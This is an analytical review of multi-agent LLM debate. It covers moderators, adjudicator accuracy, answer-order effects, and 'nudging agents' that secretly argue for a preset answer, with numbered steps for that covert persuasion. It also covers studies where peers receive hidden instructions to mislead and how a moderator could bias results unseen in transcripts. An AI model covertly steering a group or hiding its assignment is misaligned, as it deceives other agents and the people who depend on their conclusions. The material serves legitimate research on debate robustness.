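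The agents' self-reports barely differed between the two moderators. Average confidence was about 0.78 out of 1, and discomfort when updating a belief was about 0.18. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the conversation but not the agents' reasoning style. That is possible, but a language model's report of its own confidence is weak evidence about how it reasons. An agent could follow a moderator's request to compromise and still report the same confidence.

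The agreement score also has a weakness, because two texts about the same topic can resemble each other even when they take opposite sides. In another of Reza's experiments, a debate about film critics became more biased and less agreeable, yet its final agreement score was 0.77. Some of the high scores under the consensus builder may therefore reflect shared vocabulary.

None of the topics had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra agreement was an improvement. The consensus builder asks the same of both agents but makes a shared position more likely, so it can be neutral in procedure without being neutral about the outcome. If one contrarian had a sound objection, the moderator's request for common ground may have caused the group to lose it.

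### The last answer in the list

The order in which agents read one another's answers can matter as much as what the moderator asks of them. Zhang and colleagues had ten agents answer a question and then discuss it for one round. The agents revised their answers at the same time, so the conditions differed mainly in how each prompt ordered the other agents' answers. The researchers used the answer key to put correct answers last or first, and compared this with a fixed or random order.

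Fixed and random orders produced similar accuracy. Placing the correct answers last raised accuracy considerably for most of the smaller models, although nothing else in the prompts changed. The next table gives the percentages of correct answers on logic puzzles and on questions about geometric shapes.

| Model and task | Vote without discussion | Discussion, fixed order | Most common answer last | Correct answer last |
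|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, logic | 54.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logic | 60.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, shapes | 74.0 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen-plus, logic | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Stronger models had less to gain, partly because they already answered most questions correctly. On MATH500, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.4% in every order.

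The same effect can spread a wrong answer. For three questions, Zhang and colleagues assembled 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers and varied which group came first. Models tended to adopt the later view whether or not it was right. After 40 answers on one side, about 20 on the other were enough to change accuracy by 50%. Three questions are too few to establish a general ratio, but both models tested showed the same tendency.

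Outside an experiment, a moderator doesn't know which answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose placing the majority answer last. This helped in most of their tests, by up to 9.6 points, but it gives the majority an advantage beyond its numbers. When the majority is wrong, the correct minority answer moves towards the front, where it has less influence. For Qwen2.5 3B, a vote without discussion did better on the logic puzzles than a discussion in this order.

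A moderator that controls the order in which agents see the answers could favour one without arguing for it. The transcript would contain the same arguments, so someone who checked only the moderator's messages would find no bias. Showing each agent the answers in a separate random order would at least stop one answer from always coming last.

### When the adjudicator is wrong

In a vote, one agent's mistake changes the result only if enough other agents share it. An adjudicator's mistake decides the result by itself, even if every agent was right. Its accuracy depends on three quantities:

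accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × g

Here *c* is the share of questions on which at least one agent proposes the correct answer, *s* is how often the adjudicator selects the correct answer when one does, and *g* is how often the adjudicator finds it when none does.

*Meta-Moderator* reports the counts needed to calculate these values. With the untrained moderator, an agent proposed the correct answer before the debate ended on 385 of 500 MMLU questions, so *c* is 0.77. The moderator chose a wrong answer on 77 of those 385, so *s* is 0.80. With the trained moderator, debates were shorter and a correct answer appeared on only 351 questions, which lowers *c* to 0.70. But the moderator chose a wrong answer on only 15 of those, which raises *s* to 0.96 and accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%.

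The trained moderator never found a correct answer that the agents had not proposed on any of the five benchmarks, so *g* was zero. Training made it much better at choosing among the agents' answers, but its accuracy was still limited by how often they proposed a correct one. The paper's conclusion that training also makes a correct answer more likely to emerge holds only for AMC and MATH500. On the other three benchmarks, correct answers appeared less often, perhaps because the trained moderator stopped earlier.

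An adjudicator can also do worse than the vote it replaces. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions, discussed them for two rounds and voted. In 686 cases, two models outvoted the third, which was right 175 times. GPT-4o then read these debates and decided whether to overturn each vote. It corrected 70 wrong decisions but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

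He and colleagues attribute the failure to knowledge gaps that GPT-4o shares with the agents. GPT-4o may also simply have overturned too many votes. The outvoted agent was right in about 26% of all split votes but in 43% of those that GPT-4o overturned, so GPT-4o had some ability to recognise a correct minority. However, a reversal improves accuracy only if the minority is more likely to be right than the majority. GPT-4o might have done better if it had intervened only when it was very confident, but the researchers did not test this.

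Minority Sentinel overturns the majority vote only if the estimated probability that the minority is right exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.60 for word problems to 0.94 for a language-understanding test. A statistical model built from decision trees estimates this probability from 22 numbers describing the debate, such as how often agents changed position, how much support each side's reasoning received from other agents, and how GPT-4o rated the quality of the arguments.

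Minority Sentinel corrected 39 wrong decisions and overturned 9 correct ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same predictions they scored. A single threshold for all six benchmarks, which they also chose afterwards, raised accuracy by 1.1 points. The system could not recover most of the lost answers without doing harm, so 136 of the 175 correct minority agents remained outvoted.

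One could object that GPT-4o was not trained for this task, and that a trained adjudicator does beat a vote on questions with checkable answers. The three-agent results in *Meta-Moderator* support this. The moderator won on all five benchmarks, including three it was not trained on, and doubts about the scoring of MATH500 don't affect the other four results.

However, there are better ways to vote than polling three agents that have already influenced one another. The trained moderator's debates used as much text per question as roughly 8 to 21 independent step-by-step answers, depending on the benchmark, but the researchers did not test a vote among that many independent answers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, voting without discussion raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 52.4% to 60.2%. The evidence therefore supports a trained adjudicator over a vote at the end of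 the same kind of debate, but not over voting in general.

The reply also depends on having an answer key, because the moderator earns points by matching it. On a question such as whether to ban coastal development, the moderator could earn points only for matching recorded decisions. It would then steer each new group towards whatever a council would probably decide.

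## Agents that covertly argue for a known answer

The experimenter writes the correct answer into a nudging agent's prompt, so the agent only has to persuade the rest of the group.

### The nudging procedure

The experimenter first chooses a target, such as "no change" in the debate on coastal development. The nudging agent's prompt contains the question, the target, a role such as "tourism agency" and an instruction to keep the assignment secret. The other agents' prompts contain only the question and their own roles. Each round then follows the same steps:

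1. The nudging agent reads the latest answers and notes who disagrees with the target.
2. It picks one participant or one objection to address.
3. It writes an ordinary contribution that answers the objection and supports the target.
4. The other agents revise their answers.

The second step matters most when the group decides by majority. In a group of five, the nudging agent needs only two others to agree with it, so it can ignore firm opponents and focus on persuading agents that are hesitating.

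Suppose the non-profit organisation supports a ban but mentions that the affected families could not afford housing inland. The nudging agent can reply that a ban would hurt the people it should protect. If the company then proposes allowing only raised buildings, the nudging agent can ask who would pay for the inspections. Both points may be true and worth discussing, but the agent chose them because they favour "no change". It would not have mentioned a fact that favoured raised buildings. To someone reading the transcript, the agent would just look like a sceptical tourism agency.

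Models may not carry out such a plan exactly. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), persuading agents wrote down their reasoning before each action, but their messages only partly followed the planned strategies. An experimenter therefore has to check a nudging agent's messages as well as its prompt.

### City planners, senators and recorded votes

CCAgent, the second system in *Toward Deliberative AI*, applies moderation and nudging to real-world decisions. Priya Pitre introduced two datasets for it, one from interviews with city planners and one from US Senate voting records. She also proposed ways to measure the agents' behaviour, such as sycophancy and vote switching.

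In CCAgent, Pitre also trained the agents to reason more collaboratively, using a lightweight form of direct preference optimisation. This method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. According to the thesis's abstract, agents can improve both their answers and the quality of their interactions in this way. The abstract includes no prompts, conditions or figures for nudging, so it is not evidence that nudging itself helped.

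A Senate vote is weak ground truth for whether a bill was good, because senators also vote out of party loyalty or as part of a bargain. An interview is even weaker, because if an experimenter takes the target answer from an interview with a city planner, the nudging agent argues for that planner's opinion.

In their later diagnostic study, Pitre and colleagues did not score accuracy in either city planning or politics. They based their city-planning agents on interviews with non-profits, companies, public agencies and academics in Miami. Their political agents played senators such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott.

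Researchers can also use recorded votes without treating them as the answer. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), each agent represents a lawmaker, takes its position from that lawmaker's vote, and keeps it for five rounds. A mediator drafts statements, and the agents judge how well each one represents their views. Only the mediator's statement changes, so the votes determine what the participants want but not what the group should conclude.

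Researchers can also use a recorded outcome to test whether a simulation resembles the people it represents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreates a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent, then had 83 groups of six debate for three rounds. Among real panellists who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. In the six simulated versions, support after the debates ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, so every version ended with a majority for the side that lost the real poll.

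A nudging agent with the target "resume" could probably push those figures closer to the real result of 59.2%, but the simulated citizens would be no better a model of the real ones.

### Why a higher score may mean little

Even when a question has a verifiable answer, a nudging agent can raise a group's accuracy without improving anyone's reasoning. Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question without influencing each other, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time. If a nudging agent with the correct target replaces one of them, the group is wrong only when both of the others are wrong, so its accuracy rises to 84%. No agent has changed its mind, and the whole gain comes from a vote that the experimenter copied from the answer key. With the wrong target, the group would be right only 36% of the time.

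The experimenter could leave the nudging agent's vote out of the count, but its arguments would still bring the answer into the discussion. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, which means that a system being tested gets information about the correct answer that it wouldn't have in real use. A city that asks a group of agents for the best coastal policy doesn't already know it, so it couldn't give a nudging agent the answer.

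An agent that knows the answer in advance may still help other agents reason better, just as a teacher who knows the answer can help students learn by explaining it. If a nudging agent points out an arithmetic mistake and another agent redoes the calculation, the second agent has reasoned better. But the final score is the same whether that agent checked the calculation or simply gave in. A few extra comparisons would help distinguish these cases.

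| Comparison | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The same agent without a target | How much comes from adding another participant |
| The same agent with a wrong target | Whether the group follows bad arguments as readily as good ones |
| The correct target stated without reasons | How much comes from assertion alone |
| A similar new question without the nudging agent | Whether the other agents learned a method they can reuse |

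The second comparison is the most informative because, if the group moves to a wrong target as often as to a correct one, the gain in accuracy depends on who chose the target. Pitre and colleagues raise a related concern about ordinary debates, where a correct final answer can hide the fact that one agent dominated.

The design is still useful despite leakage, because a nudging agent that has the correct answer gives a rough upper bound on what persuasion can achieve in a particular group. If the agents still reject the answer on many questions, a moderator that has to find the answer itself is unlikely to do better by arguing, though it might do better in other ways, such as asking for facts that nobody has mentioned.

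The transcripts could also serve as training data. A developer could select cases in which an agent corrected a mistake after a sound objection and use them as the preferred responses in preference training. The data should also include cases in which agents rightly resisted arguments for a wrong answer. Otherwise the model might learn to always give in.

The design is best suited to testing how easily agents change their answers. Leakage matters less in these tests, because the experimenter measures movement towards a target answer, which can be correct or wrong.

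### Accepting a default

Some of the strongest evidence that LLM agents are suggestible comes from experiments without any discussion. In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. A player chooses one of several baskets, each containing several kinds of prizes, but the number of each kind is hidden. The player loses two points for each number revealed, so a good player looks at a few and then decides.

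In half of the games, the software first offered one basket as a default, which the player could accept or decline. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, though not necessarily the most valuable ones. The table shows average earnings in points. Random play would earn 150 and perfect play about 184.

| Player | Without a default | With a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
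| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

Four models each earned 179.54 points with the default, most likely because they accepted it every time. GPT-4o mini outscored people with the default, but without it scored worse than random play, mainly because it spent points to look at so many numbers. The default raised its score without making it a better player, and it would have lost points if the software had offered a poor basket and it had accepted that just as readily.

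Another version of the game came closer to what a nudging agent does. The software recommended a basket and revealed for free how many it held of its most common prize, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" When the suggestion came at the start, the software picked the basket at random. The message was true, but it drew attention to the basket's best feature and left out the rest.

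Cherep and colleagues found the models much more susceptible than people across the nudges. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of how people had played, didn't solve the problem. But none of the nudges came from another agent with its own goals, and a model might treat a default in a game as an instruction about how to play.

### Persuasion towards wrong answers

A nudging agent arguing for a wrong answer would usually fail if other agents changed their answers only for good reasons. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tests this with questions that often attract false answers, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. A second received a false answer and defended it forcefully, without admitting any doubt. A third copy of the same model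 read both texts in random order, chose one and rated its confidence.

Agarwal and Khanna gave more weight to mistakes that the judge made confidently:

weighted override rate = total confidence on questions it got wrong ÷ total confidence on all questions

Suppose the judge gets one of four questions wrong. Its confidence is 0.9 on that question and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on the others. The plain error rate is 25%, but the confidence-weighted rate is 0.9 ÷ 2.5, or 36%.

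The experiments tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even the smaller models could persuade copies of themselves to accept false answers, often with high confidence. Most judges did best when both texts were limited to about 90 to 120 words. With shorter limits, the correct explanation may have lacked the detail to be convincing. With longer texts, results varied by model, and some models became easier to mislead again.

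The comparison favours the false answer, because only its defender was instructed to persuade. The experiment shows that a confident argument for a false answer can beat a neutral explanation of the correct one, but not that it would beat an equally forceful argument for the correct one. The agents also could not reply to each other, so the one with the correct answer could not point out the other's mistakes.

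*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to covert nudging. A representative agent read answers and reasons from five peers, then made the final decision. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to choose a wrong answer and justify it plausibly, while the others tried to solve the problem. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools.

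With five honest peers, the representative did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers. Accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading, and Gemma 3 12B's accuracy dropped below 10% when all five were. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was similarly susceptible.

This may be partly sensible. If three peers had independently reached the same wrong answer, their agreement would still be evidence for it, especially on a hard question with ten options. The representative could not know that the peers were following instructions. Covert nudging by several agents exploits this by making coordinated advocacy look like independent agreement.

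The results with one misleading peer are the most relevant to a single nudging agent. They suggest that one argument among five often fails to sway a capable model, although Qwen2.5 7B began to lose accuracy with the first misleading peer. In the tests of stereotypes, the effect also depended on whether the passage contained the information needed to answer. When it didn't, the representative resisted one or two misleading peers but yielded quickly to a majority. When it did, accuracy began to fall with the first misleading peer, but more gradually.

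Ko and colleagues also varied the quality and length of the misleading arguments. Longer arguments from a single peer reduced accuracy more. In groups with three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy when those peers used more capable models. The larger Qwen2.5 14B resisted peers using the 7B model better than peers using the 14B model. In several tasks, peers using Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen representatives more than peers using GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from a model's own family may sway it more, which would make a nudging agent more effective in a group of copies of itself.

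### Repeated persuasion in a network

The misleading peers wrote only once and could not answer objections. A nudging agent usually gets several rounds, and the agents it persuades can repeat its arguments to others.

The experiments in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* include both effects. The researchers placed 18 to 42 agents in networks copied from who followed whom on Twitter. One agent argued for a policy statement and never changed its position. Over ten rounds, the others read a limited feed and could post, comment, share or follow. A second version added an opponent that argued the other side just as persistently. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with 55 statements and four models.

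After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent a question with seven options, from full disagreement to full agreement. They didn't use only the option the model chose. They took the probability it gave to each option and calculated an average belief:

belief = (0 × p₁ + 1 × p₂ + … + 6 × p₇) ÷ 6

Here p₁ is the probability of the option furthest from the statement and p₇ is the probability of the option closest to it, so belief runs from 0 to 1. The next table gives the share of agents whose belief rose by at least 0.10 in ten rounds, with the range across models and networks. With two persuaders, a rise means movement towards the one that supported the statement.

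| Network | One persuader | Two opposing persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Four sparser networks | 69–83% | 37–55% |
| Densest network | 22–52% | 49–68% |

The densest network most resembles an ordinary deliberation, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. A lone persuader was least effective there, perhaps because its posts competed with many others. But the researchers set the agents' initial beliefs by their position in the network, so the networks differed in starting opinions as well as in who read whom. The lone persuader was always the most-followed agent, an advantage that a nudging agent in a small group would not have.

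Every condition had a persuader, so some of the change in beliefs might have happened without one. Drift towards the model's own opinion is unlikely to explain all of it, because with one persuader, average beliefs generally moved away from the opinion the model expressed without any context. With two opposing persuaders, they ended much closer to that opinion. An opponent may therefore protect a group from a nudging agent, but the group can end up at the model's default opinion instead of a better judgement.

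Competition between persuaders also made agents' positions less stable. Among GPT-4o agents, 53.4% moved towards a lone persuader and ended on its side. When an opponent joined, the share that ended against the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%, and the most common pattern was to start near neutral and swing back and forth. A group that stopped after a fixed number of rounds might therefore stop while many of these agents were still changing position.

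### A stubborn minority

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) tested how many persuaders it takes to move a larger group. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policies for ten rounds, and each read everyone else's stance and reasons. Up to ten were persuaders, which always chose "strongly agree" and wrote new reasons each round. The others began at "disagree", "neutral" or "agree" and could move one step at a time on a scale from −2 to 2.

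The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved on average towards "strongly agree". Its last column comes from a mathematical model in which agents average one another's opinions.

| Fixed agents | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
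| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

On three topics, the agents moved considerably even when no agent held a fixed position, so estimating the minority's effect requires subtracting the first row from the others. Four fixed agents, 8% of the group, added between 0.28 and 0.89 points, depending on the topic, and ten added between 1.13 and 1.47 points. With two fixed agents, the group moved less on climate action than it did with none, so small differences in the table may be noise.

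The prompt may have contributed to the movement, because it included the instruction that a new opinion "must differ from the previous one by at most one category step", which a small model could misread as a request to change. The comparison with the averaging model is also less striking because Berjawi and colleagues set that model to give each agent's first opinion half the weight in every round, while the Llama agents saw only their most recent opinion and had nothing to pull them back to their first.

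One nudging agent in a group of five could have less effect than ten in a group of fifty, even though the share is the same, because the ordinary agents in the larger group read ten separate messages in favour of the same position. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that the number of apparently independent voices matters a great deal.

Persuasion of this kind can be hard to see in a transcript. Berjawi and colleagues found that ordinary agents took on the fixed agents' vocabulary even where their stated opinions had moved only moderately. In the network experiments, by contrast, agents rarely said in their posts that they had changed their minds, even when the belief measurements showed that they had. Agents who later spread a persuader's position had typically already moved towards it, and their posts then influenced others, though less than the persuader's own. By that point, deleting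 the nudging agent's messages would not remove its influence from the discussion.

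## When steering raises accuracy and when it lowers it: a model with numbers

The baseline for steering is discussion alone. In *Debate or Vote*'s mathematical model, a round of discussion leaves each agent's average chance of being right unchanged. Steering pushes agents in one direction, and this raises accuracy only if that direction is right often enough.

### Discussion without steering

In this model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

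Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After all five answer, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. On average, three of the five answers are correct, so the average weights become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. An agent's chance of being right rises to 80% if all five answers are correct and falls to 40% if only one is, but these changes cancel out over many runs.

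A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The proof in *Debate or Vote* applies when an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when agents in a line or ring read only their neighbours. The model also ignores the reasons agents give. A correct proof adds the same 1 as a lucky guess, so the model excludes by assumption the main way discussion could help.

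The final vote can get worse even if individual accuracy stays the same. In the example, each agent is right 60% of the time both before and after one round, but the majority's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7%. The agents have all read the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct mistakes that most voters share.

The experiments mostly fit the martingale model. Across seven benchmarks, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 76.9% accuracy without discussion, and the best of nine debate settings averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The accuracy of individual Qwen agents stayed nearly flat over five rounds on several benchmarks. The martingale is only an approximation, though, because their accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on word problems.

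The scoring method may explain why some earlier studies favoured discussion. When the researchers extracted answers to word problems with the method used by Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

A martingale can also be a sign of good reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move, including in debates between a model and its copy. An ideal reasoner's starting belief shouldn't predict this, because only new evidence should change the belief. But useful evidence would still move an ideal reasoner towards the truth on average, and merely counting answers doesn't.

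### Adding a drift

*Debate or Vote* created a drift by changing how agents update. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy after five rounds in which every agent read all the other agents' answers.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 70.8% |
| Agents adopt the previous majority answer 30% of the time | 75.8% |
| Agents keep a correct answer once they have given it | 82.9% |
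| Vote on the first answers, without discussion | 76.9% |

The third rule requires the answer key, as does a nudging agent with a known correct target. The second rule doesn't, but it only restores the discussion's accuracy to about that of a plain vote.

Agents can also create a drift themselves if they recognise good answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the correct answer rises on average when agents consider one another's confidence and that confidence correlates with being right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from training agents to critique what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites, alongside the martingale result, a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which a single response that strongly reflects the right idea improves the next round. These results are compatible with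 the martingale because the agents use information that a count of answers leaves out.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an exact condition for such a drift in *When Debate Helps*. New evidence raises belief in the correct answer only if the share of evidence supporting that answer is larger than the share of belief it already has. If a group puts 60% of its belief on the correct answer, evidence that supports this answer with 55% of its weight makes the group less accurate. To raise accuracy, a nudging agent must therefore favor the correct answer more strongly than the group already does, even if more than half the weight of its evidence is already on that answer.

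They also break down the gain over a vote into three parts:

gain = correct minority answers recovered + correct answers newly found − correct majority answers lost

Suppose a group gets 70 of 100 questions right by voting. On 20 of the others, at least one agent has the correct answer, and on the last 10 nobody does. If a moderator helps the group recover 8 of the 20 and find one of the 10, but talks it out of 10 of its 70 correct answers, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. A more accurate group has more correct answers that steering can overturn.

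In tests by Zhao and colleagues, discussion produced no upward drift with Qwen2.5 3B but a lasting gain over voting with the newer Qwen3 4B. Across eight test sets, debates among four Qwen3 4B agents averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of this gain came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and voting 77.5%.

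### How far one stubborn agent moves a group

A nudging agent keeps its position whatever the others write. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another, can represent such an agent:

x_i(t+1) = λ Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is agent *i*'s position in round *t*, from 0 to 1, and w_ij is the weight agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1. λ measures openness to influence. At λ = 0 an agent never moves from its first position, and at λ = 1 it only averages the positions it reads.

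Suppose all ordinary agents start at 0 and have λ = 0.8. A nudging agent stays at 1, and every ordinary agent gives it a weight of 0.25. After one round, the ordinary agents are at 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. After two, they are at 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.32.

| Round | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 1.00 |

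With λ = 0.8, the nudging agent moves the group halfway to the target although it has only a quarter of the weight, because the ordinary agents also pass its influence on to one another. If they keep no attachment to their first positions (λ = 1), it eventually wins them over completely. In that case, if the group adopts the target once its average position passes 0.5, it does so in the third round, so a debate that stops after two rounds avoids it. The calculation is the same whether the target is true or false.

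The averaging model that Berjawi and colleagues used for comparison is a Friedkin-Johnsen model with λ = 0.5 (their formula uses λ for the opposite quantity, the weight on the first opinion). On AI safety rules, a λ of about 0.95 would reproduce the 1.49-point shift that ten fixed agents caused. But the same λ predicts shifts of 0.91 points with four fixed agents and 0.53 with two, while the Llama agents moved only 0.68 and 0.25. On this topic, the agents resisted a very small minority more than the model predicts, but their shift then increased faster as the minority grew.

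### Hidden anchors and tipping points

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes deliberation among language models as a Friedkin-Johnsen process. The final beliefs are a weighted average of the initial ones, with weights that can vary by question. If deliberation only averaged beliefs, no agent could end up more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start.

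Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that agents can become more confident in an answer than any of them was at the start. They gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases with probabilities. Each agent then read one neighbour's answer and revised its own, for five rounds. In one debate, confidence in the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started above 0.60. Pokharel and Dantu explain such increases with a hidden anchor, a belief that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion and can differ from its first answer.

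They fitted both models to some runs and used them to predict the changes in others. A score of 1 means the model predicted perfectly, 0 means it did no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score means it did worse than that.

| Model | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that rose more than 0.10 above the starting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
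| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

Hidden anchors clearly improve the predictions only for Llama. The Friedkin-Johnsen model barely predicts new runs for any of the three language models, so the example with λ = 0.8 shows how influence accumulates but can't forecast a real debate. Rising confidence didn't indicate accuracy. Llama groups ended with the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two.

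A hidden anchor can make a nudging agent look more powerful than it is. Suppose the ordinary agents in the λ = 0.8 example first answer 0 but have a hidden anchor at 0.5. Without a nudging agent they drift to 0.5, and with one they settle at 0.75. Someone who compared only their first and last positions would credit the nudging agent with a shift of 0.75, when it added only 0.25.

In an averaging model, a slightly stronger push has a slightly stronger effect. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, instead borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which a small change can tip the whole group. Leaving out random variation, it takes this form for a choice between two options:

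m(t+1) = tanh[(c × m(t) + b) ÷ T]

The group's average choice *m* runs from −1, when all agents choose one option, to 1, when all choose the other. The function tanh keeps the result in that range. Conformity *c* grows with the number of other agents each agent reads, *b* is the agents' own bias, and *T* is the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make a model's outputs more random.

The tipping point lies near c ÷ T = 1. Suppose b ÷ T is 0.05, so an agent alone would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time. If c ÷ T is 0.5, the group settles at about 55%, and if it is 1.5, at about 94%. This jump, which physicists call a phase transition, becomes a more gradual change in groups of three to ten agents. Even so, a nudging agent that adds a little to *b* could have a negligible effect in one group and decide the outcome in another.

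Okawa found this pattern in several tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building a share portfolio agreed on mostly American shares within one or two rounds at low temperature, and earned lower returns. Higher temperatures weakened the bias, and so did mixing different models in another task. The fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative, which in the equation should weaken a majority, yet GPT-4.1 Nano groups still reached a nearly uniform biased choice at low temperature. In the simplified tasks, agents saw only one another's choices, so the results are weak evidence of how agents respond to reasons.

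Recent models may be much harder to move on questions of opinion. In Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, groups of two or three agents, including GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B, discussed 50 political and social questions. Their final choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to be friendly and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to be hostile. A moderator that asks for a friendly tone could therefore greatly increase stated agreement while hardly changing the vote. No agent was secretly assigned an answer to promote, so a persistent nudging agent might have moved the others further.

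### How reliable a nudging agent has to be

Suppose five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 83.7% of the time, so steering raises accuracy only if it does better than that.

Now add a nudging agent that doesn't vote. Each of the five copies its answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise relies on its own judgement. When the nudging agent is right, each voter is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority is right 97.3% of the time. When it is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority is right only 23.5% of the time. If the nudging agent is also right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy is

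0.7 × 97.3% + 0.3 × 23.5% = 75.2%

The group loses 8.5 points of accuracy by listening to an agent that is as accurate as any of its members. The nudging agent has to be right about 81.5% of the time for the group to break even. The next table repeats the calculation for other copying probabilities.

| Probability of copying | Majority right if nudging agent is right | Majority right if it is wrong | Accuracy with a 70% nudging agent | Break-even reliability |
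|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.7% | 61.1% | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 97.3% | 23.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 2.2% | 70.5% | 83.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 70.0% | 83.7% |

The more the agents copy, the closer the nudging agent must come to the accuracy of the whole group.

The most doubtful assumption behind these figures is that the voters make independent mistakes, since copies of one model often make the same ones. In the extreme case where all five would give the same answer by themselves, a plain vote is right only 70% of the time, and the nudging agent breaks even at 70% accuracy. Shared mistakes therefore make steering easier to justify, as long as the nudging agent doesn't share them too. This reasoning fits Wu and colleagues' finding that group diversity was one of the main drivers of success in their logic puzzles.

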